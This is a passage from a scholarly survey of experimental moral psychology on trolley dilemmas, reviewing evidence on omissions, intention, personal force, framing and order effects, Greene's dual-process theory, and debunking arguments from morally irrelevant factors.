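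A more basic doubt is that the acts and omissions in these stories may break different rules. Ellen breaks a rule against lying when she deceives the police, but if she stays silent she breaks at most a duty to come forward, which many people think is weaker or does not exist. Several students in the original experiment mentioned the wrongness of lying, and one thought Ellen had a right to mind her own business. Willemsen and Reuter (2016) argue in *Is there really an omission effect?* that earlier experiments failed to match the rules broken by acts and omissions. In their own experiments, the effect disappeared once the rules were equivalent, even when the agent foresaw and intended the harm. They conclude that people have no basic moral tendency to judge acts more harshly than omissions.

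How much this result shows depends on why the rules usually differ. If ordinary morality has strict rules against harming people and weaker rules about helping them, an experimenter who makes the rules equal may be removing the difference that defenders of the doing and allowing distinction believe in. Making the rules equal is also difficult. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* argues that participants often don't accept a researcher's assumptions about which choice a moral rule requires, and that this is almost unavoidable when researchers swap acts and omissions while trying to keep the rules the same.

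### Which principles people can state

An experiment may show that people's judgements fit a principle without showing that they had the principle in mind. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, therefore asked people to explain themselves. They tested three principles:

- The action principle: harm caused by an act is worse than harm caused by an omission.
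- The intention principle: harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect.
- The contact principle: harm involving physical contact with the victim is worse than harm without it.

Cushman and colleagues asked visitors to a website to rate pairs of dilemmas that differed in only one of these respects, and then to justify any difference between their two ratings. People's judgements generally followed all three principles, but in their explanations they generally appealed to the action and contact principles and not to the intention principle. Roughly 80% gave an adequate justification based on the action principle where it applied, compared with about 60% for contact and 30% for intention. Some who noticed that contact had influenced them were reluctant to defend it as a moral reason.

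*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), a larger web study by the same group, looked more closely at the contrast between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. It used two versions of the loop case, in which the side track rejoins the main line. In the first, a large man on the loop is the only thing that can stop the trolley. In the second, a heavy weight on the loop will stop it, and a man is standing in front of the weight. The bystander throws the same switch and one man dies in both versions, but the bystander needs him to be there only in the first. About 56% of participants judged throwing the switch permissible in the first version, and about 72% in the second. Very few could give a reason that explained the difference.

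This contrast changes judgements much less than the contrast between the switch and the footbridge. In the same study, approval was about 85% for the switch and 12% for the footbridge. Using someone as a means therefore makes some difference by itself, but it cannot explain most of the gap between the two standard cases.

The finding about the action principle matters because moral intuitions, by definition, involve no conscious reasoning. If most people can explain their verdicts by saying that killing is worse than letting die, they may have reached those verdicts by applying a principle they already accepted. An argument against unreflective intuitions would then not apply to its best-known target, or would at least need to show that the principle itself rests on such intuitions. The judgements in the tennis experiment were not hasty either, since Spranca and colleagues wanted people's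 considered views and so paid participants by the hour and asked for written reasons.

However, people can state a principle without having used it to make their judgements. If they react first and look for a reason afterwards, they may find the action principle easily because it is familiar from law and everyday morality, while the intention principle is harder to put into words. Being unable to state a principle is stronger evidence, because people who cannot state it even when asked to explain a pattern that fits it probably did not consciously apply it.

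Some of what affects these judgements may not be specifically moral. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the contrasts between act and omission and between means and side effect also affect nonmoral judgements, and that this helps explain their effects on moral judgement. The nonmoral judgements most likely to matter are those about causation and intention. On this account, people blame John more when he recommends the dressing because they see him as causing the stomach ache more. This fits the reason most of the students in the tennis experiment gave.

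### Personal force

*Moral Tribes* (Greene, 2013) gives approval rates for the footbridge variants that Greene and colleagues devised. About 31% of participants approved of pushing the man by hand and 33% of pushing him with a pole, so touching him made almost no difference. Approval rose to 59% when the bystander on the footbridge used a switch to drop the man through a trap door, and was 63% when the switch was somewhere else, so closeness made little difference either. Approval depended on whether the bystander's own muscles supplied the force that hit the man.

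But Greene and colleagues concluded that the effect of personal force "depends entirely on intention", by which they mean whether the agent harms the victim as a means. About 81% approved of the rescuer who knocks a man off the footbridge while running to the switch, although he uses as much personal force as someone who pushes. People object most strongly when the agent uses personal force and harms the victim as a means.

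The two factors do not explain everything. The loop and trap door cases match on both, yet Greene reports 81% approval for the loop and only about 60% for the trap door, so something else about dropping a man onto a track must bother people. The loop figure is also far above the 56% in the web study by Hauser and colleagues. That gap shows how much approval rates depend on the sample and the exact story, so comparisons within one study are safer.

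Another difficulty is that participants may not believe the story. Someone who doubts that a man's body would stop a trolley has a good practical reason not to push him, whatever they think about force. Greene and colleagues introduced a way to control for such real-world expectations. They also left open what counts as personal force, and The Psychologist reported that they did not know whether throwing or pulling someone has the same effect as pushing him.

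*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma in Eastern, Southern and Western countries in a culturally diverse sample* (Bago et al., 2022) repeated these experiments with more than 27,000 participants in 45 countries. Personal force lowered approval in all three groups of countries. The combined effect of force and intention was clear in the Western group, but the results for the Eastern and Southern groups were inconclusive and depended on which participants were excluded. The dislike of personal force therefore seems very widespread, but the claim that force matters only when the victim is used as a means is well supported only in the West.

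### Order and wording

Unlike acts, intentions and muscular force, the order in which someone reads two cases and the words used to describe them are not features of the cases themselves. Nobody thinks the bystander's choice becomes better or worse because a reader has just thought about a different bystander.

Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill studied the effects of wording and order in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (1996). They gave different groups of students the same trolley dilemmas, but described the options by who would be killed or by who would be saved. Students agreed more readily with an option when the description mentioned saving. In another experiment, they changed the order of the dilemmas. In a set of trolley dilemmas, students approved more strongly of acting when a dilemma came first than when it came last.

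Later research confirms the effect of wording but suggests that it is modest. McDonald (2021) reports a meta-analysis of 146 experiments, with almost 50,000 participants, on valence framing (describing the same thing in positive or negative terms). In experiments where each participant saw only one description, the average effect on moral judgements was 0.50, about the same as the effect of omission. Correcting for publication bias reduced this average to 0.22.

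The order in which cases are presented also affects the judgements of professional philosophers, even though many of them know the cases well and have settled views about them. In *Expertise in moral reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave pairs of cases in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some pairs concerned means and side effects, and others concerned acts and omissions. The order affected all three groups to a similar degree. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. For example, their support for the doctrine of double effect depended partly on which trolley case they saw first.

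This result is harder to dismiss than a shift in people's reactions to a single case, because philosophers often use a general principle to decide which of their reactions to trust, and here the order of the cases influenced the principle too. People tend to judge the switch more harshly after condemning the push, but their view of the push changes less. They may be trying to be consistent, in which case the order determines which verdict they extend to the other case.

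In a follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or already had a stable opinion about it, were no less affected than the rest. The experiments tested only a few kinds of scenario, so they do not show that expertise never helps.

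Königs (2020), in *Experimental ethics, intuitions, and morally irrelevant factors*, advises caution about findings of this kind because many results in psychology have failed to replicate. His warning covers a mixed group of studies that also includes experiments on disgust and cleanliness. The effects of order and wording have more support than a single surprising result would.

The studies in the table below use different measures, so their effect sizes do not form a ranking.

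| Feature | Size of effect | How well it has replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Act instead of omission | *d* about 0.45 | Well for simple stories, but the effect may vanish when both break equivalent rules |
| Victim as means instead of side effect | 56% against 72% approval in matched loop cases | Similar contrasts appear in several studies, but approval of the loop case varies widely |
| Personal force on a victim used as a means | About 31% approval with force, 60% without | Personal force lowers approval in all three groups of countries |
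| Personal force where the harm is a side effect | Little or none | Well in Western countries, inconclusive elsewhere |
| Wording in terms of saving or killing | *d* = 0.50 for positive and negative wording generally, or 0.22 after correction | Well across many experiments, though the effect is probably small |
| Order of the cases | About as large for philosophers as for others | Found repeatedly, including among philosophers in two studies by the same researchers |

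## Whether the judgements are fast and emotional

The best-known explanation of how people reach moral verdicts is the dual-process theory of Greene and his colleagues. As Berker states it, emotional processes drive characteristically deontological judgements, "cognitive" processes drive characteristically consequentialist ones, and the two compete over the final verdict. Greene's group calls a process emotional if it pushes a person directly towards a response, as disgust does. They call a process "cognitive" if it handles information that does not by itself push anyone towards a response, as in arithmetic. Emotional processes tend to be fast and use little information, while reasoning is slower but can deal with any subject.

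On this theory, the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge triggers a strong negative reaction. Reasoning about harms and benefits favours the push, but in most people the reaction overrides this reasoning. The thought of throwing a switch triggers a weak reaction or none, so they follow the reasoning. Philosophers have usually associated deontology with reason and consequentialism with feeling, and the theory reverses this.

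The theory claims that the judgements are both fast and emotional, and either claim could be true without the other. Someone may see instantly and without emotion that five is more than one, or may become uneasy about a plan only gradually.

### Brain scans

Greene's group published their first test in 2001, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates activity in each part of the brain from blood oxygen levels. In two experiments with nine people each, participants read more than fifty short stories during scanning and pressed a button to say whether a proposed action was appropriate. About a third of the stories had nothing to do with morality. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the action would seriously injure particular people and did more than redirect an existing threat, as in the footbridge case. They called all other moral dilemmas "impersonal",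 including the one in which a driver diverts a trolley.

During personal dilemmas, participants showed more activity in brain areas that earlier research had linked with emotion, such as the medial prefrontal cortex. During impersonal dilemmas, they showed more activity in areas linked with working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. This comparison is between types of dilemma, and Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that it does not show any difference in brain activity between people who approve of a harmful action and people who condemn it.

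A larger study in 2004 compared the two answers. It added 32 new participants to nine of the original ones and focused on personal dilemmas that people answered slowly, such as whether to kill a crying baby to save many townspeople. When participants approved of the harm, they showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area linked with abstract reasoning and self-control. Difficult dilemmas also increased activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers think detects conflict between responses. Greene's group concluded that people who approved had used reasoning to overcome an emotional reaction.

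One result did not fit, because the posterior cingulate, which the researchers had linked with emotion, was also more active when people approved. Greene later suggested that the emotions behind deontological judgements work like an alarm, while those behind consequentialist judgements work like a currency that people can weigh. Berker replies that the only support for this contrast seems to be Greene's own experience of thinking about the cases.

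It is also hard to infer emotion or reasoning from activity in a brain area, because most areas do several things. According to Quinlan and Cohen, the areas that Greene's group associated with emotion largely belong to what researchers now call the default mode network. This network is active when people's minds wander, and one experiment linked its activity to how much detail people were holding in mind, not to the emotional tone of the experience. The scans are therefore compatible with the theory but support it only weakly.

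The division of the stories into personal and impersonal was also a poor guide to the conflict between deontology and consequentialism. *Does Neuroscience Undermine Deontological Moral Theory?* gives the example of someone considering hiring a black-market surgeon to kidnap a stranger and cut out one of his eyes for a transplant. The researchers classified this story as impersonal, yet 97% of participants thought hiring the surgeon was inappropriate, as most deontologists would. Other researchers showed a later version of the stories to five professional philosophers, who found a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option in fewer than half of the stories.

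### Response times and distraction

The 2001 paper also reported that, in personal dilemmas, people took 6.8 seconds on average to approve and 5.0 seconds to disapprove. Greene's group thought people who approved were slower because they first had to overcome their emotional reaction.

These averages combined answers to very different stories. In one, a young architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building. Almost everyone immediately says no, so the story adds many fast disapprovals and hardly any approvals. Stories like this make disapproval seem faster overall, even if the two answers take equally long in every story that people find difficult. In 2009, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues removed the stories in which fewer than 5% of participants approved, and the predicted pattern disappeared. Greene (2009) accepted that they had "convincingly overturned" his group's interpretation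 of the response times, but argued that newer studies still supported the theory.

One of those studies, from 2008, used cognitive load, meaning a second task that occupies people's attention. Greene's group asked 82 students to judge difficult personal dilemmas while digits moved across the screen, and to press a key whenever they saw a 5. If approving of a harm requires reasoning, the extra task should interfere with approval but not with disapproval. It slowed approval and had no effect on the speed of disapproval, but participants approved just as often with the task as without it.

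Later experiments with more participants found little effect. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, about 1,100 people judged dilemmas either under time pressure or after a compulsory delay. They gave the consequentialist answer 48.6% of the time under pressure and 45.3% after the delay. The theory predicts a difference in the opposite direction, but this one was not statistically significant. Cognitive load had no significant effect in a second experiment with 311 people.

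Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Researchers in these studies had tried to encourage reasoning, for example by telling people to think carefully, or to hinder it with distraction, tiredness or a deadline. The average effect was in the direction the theory predicts, but it was tiny and narrowly missed statistical significance (*g* = 0.06, which can be read like *d*). Small studies that contradicted the theory also seemed to be missing from the literature. Two correction methods gave estimates of −0.02 and −0.11, although the second tends to overcorrect.

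Greene's group had recommended testing the theory only on personal dilemmas, where the emotional reaction should be strongest. Studies that used only these dilemmas had an average effect of 0.03. Another possible defence is that the distractions and deadlines did not prevent people from reasoning. Among studies that included a check that their method worked, Rehren found a statistically significant effect of 0.11. Reasoning may therefore make people slightly more consequentialist, but the effect is far too small to explain why so many more people approve of the switch than of the push.

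Reasoning can also make people more sensitive to moral rules without making them more sensitive to consequences. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* found this effect in participants who thought about their reasons, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. The study's method separates these two sensitivities from each other and from how reluctant people are to act at all. More intelligent people also don't seem to favour consequentialist answers. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found no correlation between intelligence and these answers among 675 people, although many earlier studies had found that people who put more effort into thinking gave such answers more often.

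### Which answer comes first

Even without McGuire's objection, response times are hard to interpret because people usually take longer to give an answer they rarely give. Someone who condemns nearly every sacrifice will probably hesitate before approving of one, whatever processes are involved. To account for this, Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay estimated in 2017 how long each answer takes when a person is equally likely to give either. They used all the answers in an experiment to estimate how consequentialist each person was and how hard it was to approve of the sacrifice in each dilemma. A person should be equally likely to give either answer when their consequentialism matches the dilemma's difficulty.

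If people reach the consequentialist answer by correcting an earlier reaction, that answer should still take longer at this point. Across 26 data sets, Baron and Gürçay found essentially no difference in response time. But people who gave more consequentialist answers were slower in general, whichever answer they were giving. This may explain why consequentialism sometimes seems to go with careful thought.

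Researchers have also tracked how participants move a computer mouse as they answer. If people first lean towards condemning the harm and then change their minds, the pointer should often start moving towards "no" and then turn towards "yes". In two sets of experiments, the pointer turned from "no" to "yes" about as often as from "yes" to "no".

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys used a more direct test in *The intuitive greater good* (2019). They asked participants to answer each dilemma twice. In its strictest form, their two-response method works as follows:

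1. The participant memorises a complicated pattern of dots, which leaves less working memory for anything else.
2. While remembering the pattern, the participant gives the first answer that comes to mind, before a deadline.
3. The participant sees the same dilemma again, with no pattern to remember and no deadline, and gives a final answer after thinking it over.
4. The researchers compare the two answers.

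If people must correct an intuition to reach the consequentialist answer, those who end up approving of the sacrifice should usually have condemned it at first. Quinlan and Cohen report that participants switched from condemning to approving in only about 11% of the pairs of answers. They approved both times in about 74% and condemned both times in about 10%. So 87.5% of the final consequentialist answers matched the participant's first answer, which suggests that most of them began as intuitions.

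Some participants may still have corrected their first judgements on reflection. About half of those who first condemned a sacrifice later approved of it, whereas only about one in sixteen changed from approval to condemnation. The overall approval rate of about 85% is also far higher than the usual rate for pushing the man off the footbridge, so these dilemmas may have provoked a weaker reaction on average. A stronger reaction might make approval slower. The method also cannot completely rule out reasoning before the first answer, and participants who already knew the trolley problem could have repeated an earlier verdict.

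People who condemn sacrifices also seem to notice the benefits quickly. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, report evidence that people who give deontological answers are intuitively sensitive to the consequentialist side of a dilemma. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys argues more generally that psychologists should stop assuming only deliberation can produce certain answers. Greene has since accepted that neither kind of answer is reliably faster, but he still thinks deontological answers are more emotional and consequentialist ones more rational.

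### Brain damage and learned aversions

The best evidence that emotion matters comes from patients with brain damage, because comparing them with other people suggests what happens when part of the emotional system stops working properly, which a brain scan doesn't. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that is involved in social emotions. Skin measurements confirmed that these patients' emotional responses were weak. In difficult personal dilemmas, they approved of harming one person to save others much more often than healthy people did, and more often than people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

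The patients do not fit the theory perfectly. In *Response to Greene*, Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007) observe that people with this kind of damage also punish uncooperative players more heavily in economic games, which does not look like a general loss of emotion. They think the damage affects some moral feelings and spares others, and see no need to assume a contest between emotion and reason. The wording of the questions also complicates the evidence. Berker notes that Koenigs and colleagues asked participants whether they would perform the action, not whether it was appropriate, and people may admit that they would do something they think is wrong.

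Damage to other areas can have the opposite effect. Five people with damage to the basolateral amygdala, which helps people choose actions based on their outcomes, refused to sacrifice one person even to save thousands. Several studies have found that people with damage to the hippocampus, which is involved in memory and in imagining scenes, condemn such sacrifices unusually often, though not every study has found this. These groups are small, but if a single process produced all moral judgements, it would be hard to explain why damage to different areas shifts them in opposite directions.

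In 2013, Cushman and Molly Crockett separately proposed explanations based on research into learning. Cushman distinguishes two ways people assign value to possible actions. Action-based value attaches directly to a type of action and depends on how similar actions turned out in the past. When a child pushes other children, they cry and adults scold the child, who gradually comes to feel that pushing is bad and may still feel this when a push would save lives. Outcome-based value attaches to results, so a person using it has to work out what each action would cause and compare the results.

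Both involve feeling, since people have to care about deaths before they can count them as a cost. This would make the posterior cingulate result less surprising. Outcome-based judgement does not have to be slow either, at least when it only compares five lives with one. The theory could also explain the effect of personal force, because people have much more experience of pushing others than of operating trolley switches. It explains the two loop cases in the previous section less easily. The bystander throws the same switch in both, yet fewer people approve when the victim's body is needed to stop the trolley, so a value learned for throwing switches cannot by itself explain the difference.

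The theory may also help explain why people judge acts more harshly than omissions. People have learned to dislike specific types of action, and doing nothing is not one of them, so a harmful omission may seem bad only to those who think about its results. Alternatively, people may consciously apply the principle that killing is worse than letting die, which most can state when asked to explain their judgements.

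In 2012, Cushman, Greene and colleagues tested this alternative with fMRI, comparing how harshly people judged harmful acts and omissions. If the difference came from consciously applying a principle, people with the largest difference should have shown the most activity in the frontoparietal control network, a group of brain areas involved in deliberate, effortful thinking. Instead, activity in this network was associated with condemning harmful omissions, and therefore with judging acts and omissions more alike. The researchers concluded that people automatically judge omissions more leniently and need controlled thinking to condemn them.

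This is some evidence that a debunking argument against intuitions can apply to the difference between acts and omissions, even though people can state a principle that fits it. But it does not show that the automatic response is emotional. Inferring effort from the control network is also uncertain in the same way as inferring emotion from other brain areas. People might need more thought just to work out how someone who did nothing contributed to a death.

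### What approval of a sacrifice measures

The philosopher Guy Kahane doubts that the consequentialist answer, approving of a sacrifice that saves more lives, reveals much about consequentialism. Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, requires equal concern for everyone's well-being, which is why it permits harming one person to save five. But someone could approve of the push because the thought of killing a stranger does not bother them much, without caring especially about the five.

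Some studies support this suspicion. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* found that people who feel less concern for others are more likely to give consequentialist answers to the trolley dilemmas. *Cold or calculating?*, an imaging study of 16 people, linked consequentialist answers that most people find counterintuitive to a reduced emotional aversion to harming. These findings fit the idea that aversion leads people to condemn the push, but they undermine the other half of Greene's theory, because a person who lacks the aversion may approve of the push without much reasoning about the greater good.

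Kahane also argues that the apparent link between deontology and intuition comes from the choice of dilemmas. Most people find the deontological answer intuitive in the footbridge case, but in other cases they find the utilitarian answer intuitive. For instance, most people think it is fine to tell a white lie that does some good, but a strict rule against lying forbids it. To find such cases, Kahane and colleagues asked 18 people for their unreflective opinions and counted an answer as intuitive if at least 12 gave it. They used eight dilemmas with an intuitive deontological answer and ten with an intuitive utilitarian one. If dilemmas of both kinds exist, experiments that use only the first kind cannot show that deontological judgements in general are more intuitive.

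The usual dilemmas also fail to separate disapproval of harm from reluctance to intervene. The consequentialist answer is almost always to do something, so someone who prefers to stay out of other people's affairs will look like a deontologist. A single choice can thus have several explanations. Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski partly addressed this problem by adapting an existing method, process dissociation, to moral dilemmas. Their version adds dilemmas in which intervening would cause more harm than it prevents. A person who cares about outcomes should refuse to intervene in these, while a person who does not mind harming people might still intervene. Researchers can then score each participant separately on concern about outcomes and aversion to harm.

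Rehren found 12 studies that had tried to encourage or hinder reasoning and could be analysed this way. Encouraging reasoning seemed to raise the score for concern about outcomes by 0.11, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.23, so there may be no effect. Quinlan and Cohen object that even these scores depend on assuming in advance which answer each process would give. For example, someone who tries to produce the best outcome but makes a mistake would count as not having tried.

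What people say about a story may differ from what they would do. Quinlan and Cohen describe an experiment with an electric-shock machine attached to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. Participants could let the five mice receive a painful but non-lethal shock, or press a button to send it to the single mouse. When the situation was only described in writing, 34% of participants left the five to be shocked, compared with 16% when participants faced the actual cages. Participants' scores on questionnaires about moral dilemmas did not predict their decisions with the actual cages.

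### What a debunking argument can still use

The claim that people first condemn a sacrifice and can approve of it only after slower reasoning has not held up. There is better support for the weaker claim that the thought of a harmful action, such as a push, can provoke an aversion that depends partly on emotion. This aversion competes with a concern for outcomes, which may arise just as quickly. Much of this evidence still comes from small groups of patients. Quinlan and Cohen also think the theory is too flexible to test properly, because its defenders can respond to a failed prediction by saying that the dilemma did not arouse enough emotion.

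Without the claim about speed, one simple debunking argument no longer favours consequentialism. If people should distrust their condemnation of the push because it comes to mind without reasoning, they should also distrust any approval of sacrifices that comes to mind the same way.

An argument against emotional judgements can still use the weaker claim, but it also needs a moral premise. Fear often alerts people to real danger, and an aversion to pushing people off bridges may likewise respond to something that makes pushing them wrong. To show that the aversion is unreliable, a debunker has to explain what it responds to, or where it comes from, and why that should count against it.

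The argument about personal force requires only that muscular force changes people's verdicts and that such force makes no moral difference, so it does not depend on dual-process theory. If both premises are true, the argument works just as well against a judgement that someone reaches slowly and calmly. This is one reason Berker thinks the brain scans add nothing to it.

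## The argument from morally irrelevant factors

Peter Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), and Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), argued that people condemn the push in the footbridge case because of something that makes no moral difference. At the time, both thought this factor was the "up close and personal" nature of the killing. Singer held that it doesn't matter morally whether someone killed in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only two hundred years ago.

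The argument has this general form:

1. People's judgement about a case responds to factor F.
2. F is morally irrelevant.
3. So the judgement deserves less weight than it would otherwise have.

As Berker reconstructs their argument, Greene and Singer draw the stronger conclusion that deontological intuitions have no genuine normative force, while consequentialist intuitions keep theirs. This needs the further premise that consequentialist intuitions have no similar defect. *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene 2014) specifies the morally irrelevant factor more precisely, suggesting that in many cases it is personal force.

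The argument from irrelevant factors doesn't need a list of correct answers to moral dilemmas, only a claim about what cannot make an answer correct. This makes it better than the argument that deontological intuitions are unreliable because they come from emotional reactions, which rely on quick rules of thumb. Berker objects to the rules-of-thumb argument because psychologists can call a rule of thumb about probability unreliable only when they know the correct answers, and the correct answers to moral dilemmas are in dispute. Some rules of thumb also never fail, such as the rule that a whole number is divisible by three whenever its digits add up to a multiple of three.

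### Personal force and omission compared

The second premise is easy to accept when the factor is personal force. Two bystanders might each use a man's body to stop the trolley, one by pushing him and the other by opening a trap door under him. It would be strange to say that the second killing was less wrong because gravity supplied the force. Even Berker, who rejects the argument, thinks no reasonable philosopher would claim that it matters whether someone kills with bare hands or from a distance.

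The first premise is harder to state correctly, because people may be responding to a combination of features. In Western samples, personal force lowers approval mainly when the agent uses the victim as a means. Kumar and May note that Greene groups the features together as prototypically violent acts, which harm someone actively, personally and as a means to an end. They doubt that this combination is morally irrelevant, because it resembles the legal notion of battery.

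A debunker can reply that pushing the man and dropping him through the trap door are both active and both use him as a means, so force is the obvious explanation of why people judge them differently. But force might matter morally when combined with these features, even if it matters nowhere else. Kagan's warning against adding up moral features applies to debunkers as well as to their opponents. The debunker must therefore claim that muscular force makes no moral difference even when the agent uses the victim as a means. That claim is still plausible, but a comparison with harmless pushes, or with the rescuer who accidentally knocks a man off the bridge, cannot establish it.

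Berker also doubts that the experiments isolated personal force. Greene's group did not test what people think if the bystander forces the man off the bridge at knifepoint, threatens his family or tricks him into stepping backwards. If people condemn these acts as strongly as the push, muscular force is not what bothers them. Greene's group also found in the same study that participants who were not sure the sacrifice would save the five were more likely to condemn it. If a push seems less certain to work than a trap door, this doubt could explain part of the difference in approval.

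Finding the right factor may be as hard as solving the original trolley problem. Greene first proposed that people react against starting a new threat that seriously injures a particular person. But Frances Kamm had already described a case in which five people are sitting on a giant revolving tray in the trolley's path, and the only way to save them is to push the tray round, which swings it into a bystander and kills him. Kamm thinks the push is permissible, although it starts a new threat. Greene accepted that his proposal failed. He later argued that force matters only when the agent uses the victim as a means. This view fits Kamm's case better, since the bystander's death does nothing to save the five.

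The argument can also be applied to omissions. People judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. Whether harm comes from an act or an omission is morally irrelevant. Therefore, the harsher judgement deserves less weight. The second premise comes close to denying the belief being challenged. People who believe that killing is worse than letting die will reject it, and those who accept it have already given up that belief, so they don't need an experiment. By contrast, someone may condemn the push for years without thinking that muscular force matters, then learn from an experiment that force influenced their judgement.

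A debunker can support the premise about omissions with the philosophical arguments of Rachels, Bennett or Kagan. But if those arguments succeed, they refute the belief directly, and the psychology only helps explain why people held it.

The debunker might do better to attack the narrower contrast between moving and keeping still. Many philosophers who think doing harm is worse than allowing it would agree that bodily movement does not matter in itself. On Foot's view, for example, an actor who stays at home still spoils the performance. The debunker would then need experiments that vary one contrast while holding the other fixed. One could ask whether people judge a doctor more harshly for switching off a ventilator than for failing to restart one that has stopped by itself. Most published experiments vary both contrasts at once, so they do not show that people are responding to movement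 rather than to the difference between doing and allowing harm.

Whether a factor seems irrelevant can also depend on how someone describes it. Kumar and May give the example of people who accept affirmative action for black applicants but not for white ones. The difference seems irrelevant if described as skin colour, but may well matter if described as a history of mistreatment. They raise the same objection to Singer's question. Killing "in a way that was possible a million years ago" includes refusing to share food, and killing in a modern way includes advanced torture, so old and new methods may also differ in ways that matter.

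Berker accuses Greene of switching between two descriptions of the same factor. Greene sorted the dilemmas by a technical criterion about new threats and serious injury, but argued that the factor was irrelevant by returning to the loose idea of killing "up close and personal". Whether someone has created a new threat is much less obviously irrelevant than how close they were standing. Bruni (2013), in *Experimental moral psychology and its normative implications*, objects more generally that judgements about moral relevance are often deeply controversial, so Greene cannot take them for granted. Bruni's example is the claim that spatial distance does not affect what people owe each other.

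### What the experiments add

Greene and Singer both admit that the second premise is a moral claim, which brain scans cannot establish. Berker argues that this makes the neuroscience irrelevant to the argument. Once we know which features a judgement responds to, and have decided whether those features matter, it makes no difference which part of the brain produced the judgement. Scanning people while they decide whether personal force is relevant would not help, because we would then have to decide whether the features behind that decision were relevant, and the same problem would recur with each further scan.

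Berker does allow neuroscience an indirect role. If one brain area is active whenever people condemn certain killings, and researchers already know that it distinguishes intentional from unintentional actions in nonmoral cases, they might check whether intention explains the moral verdicts. Berker compares this to a mathematician who suggests trying a particular theorem in a proof. The suggestion may be very useful, but the proof does not rest on the mathematician's word.

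Greene replies by emphasising the first premise. People often cannot tell by introspection what influences their judgements, so it takes research to find out. In the 2014 paper, Greene calls this the direct route from science to ethics. Research shows what a judgement responds to, and that finding, combined with a moral premise that ideally nobody disputes, supports a moral conclusion.

This reply answers only part of the objection. It explains why experiments are useful, but the useful ones change a feature of the story and record people's verdicts, which doesn't require a brain scanner. Berker also complained that Greene identified the factor from the armchair. This complaint is fair to the first brain-imaging studies, for which researchers sorted the dilemmas in advance. It is less fair to the later studies of personal force, though Berker thinks those also have serious flaws.

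Greene's own example of the direct route shows how hard it is to find an undisputed moral premise. According to Micah Lott, who thinks the route fails, Greene uses it to debunk the inclination to condemn all incest. In the standard story, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. Greene thinks people condemn them because of an automatic aversion. But Kumar and May report Peter Railton's reply that the aversion may be a response to the harm that incest regularly does, which these siblings risked and avoided only by luck. If so, the aversion is a response to a morally relevant factor.

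Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell proposed a repair in 2012. Instead of attacking one judgement, the debunker attacks a pair of them. Kumar and May give an improved version:

1. One difference between two similar cases is the main reason why a person judges them differently.
2. That difference is morally irrelevant.
3. So the person is not justified in holding both judgements.

This suits what experimenters can measure. People's judgments about the push have many causes, and no experiment is likely to identify them all. But if approval rises when a trap door replaces the push and nothing else changes, the experimenter has good evidence about why people judge the two cases differently.

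Kumar and May illustrate the argument with a study of parole judges, who granted about 65% of requests just after a meal and almost none just before one. Meal times seemed to affect the decisions, which nobody, including the judges, would have known without the data. The argument also needs the moral premise that when a judge eats is irrelevant to whether a prisoner deserves parole, but that premise requires no experiment. Because this example needs both the empirical premise and the moral one, it is the best answer to the charge that the science contributes nothing. Kumar and May add that a single study would be too little to support the argument.

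### Which verdict should change

Applied to the parole study, the argument shows only that the judges should treat similar prisoners alike. People who hear about the study often conclude that hungry judges are too harsh, but Kumar and May point out that the data fit equally well with well-fed judges being too lenient.

In *Experimental ethics, intuitions, and morally irrelevant factors*, Königs explains why the argument also cannot single out the deontological verdict in the trolley cases. If people condemn a killing because it involves a push, they also approve of a similar killing by trap door because it doesn't, so both verdicts depend on the irrelevant factor. Condemning both killings is as consistent as approving of both.

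Königs also gives a racial version. Suppose people disapprove of sacrificing a black man to save several others but approve of sacrificing a white man. Ethnicity plainly should not matter here, but we cannot tell from its influence on people's judgments whether such sacrifices are right or wrong.

In some cases, such as Singer's argument about the drowning child, people are so sure of one verdict that only the other can change. If distance does not matter, then either we must help distant strangers or we may leave the child in the pond. Hardly anyone will accept the second option, so the argument counts against ignoring distant strangers. Königs thinks this may be an argument from irrelevance that succeeds. But it is disputed whether distance itself affects people's judgments. Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann found that its apparent effect came from other things that usually go with it, such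 as how directly people learn of the need and how effective their help would be. Greene replied that at least some of these factors are irrelevant too.

The trolley cases have no such fixed point. Someone certain that five deaths are worse than one will start to approve of the push, while someone certain that nobody may use a man's body to stop a trolley will start to condemn the trap door. If a debunker also persuades the second person that the difference between means and side effect is irrelevant, that person may then refuse to turn the trolley in the switch case, as Thomson eventually did for other reasons.

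Greene recognises the problem. Kumar and May explain that he relies on a second argument, the "indirect route", to favour consequentialism. According to this argument, automatic reactions are untrustworthy when people face problems they have too little experience with. The argument therefore depends on where the reactions come from, not only on which features of a case trigger them.

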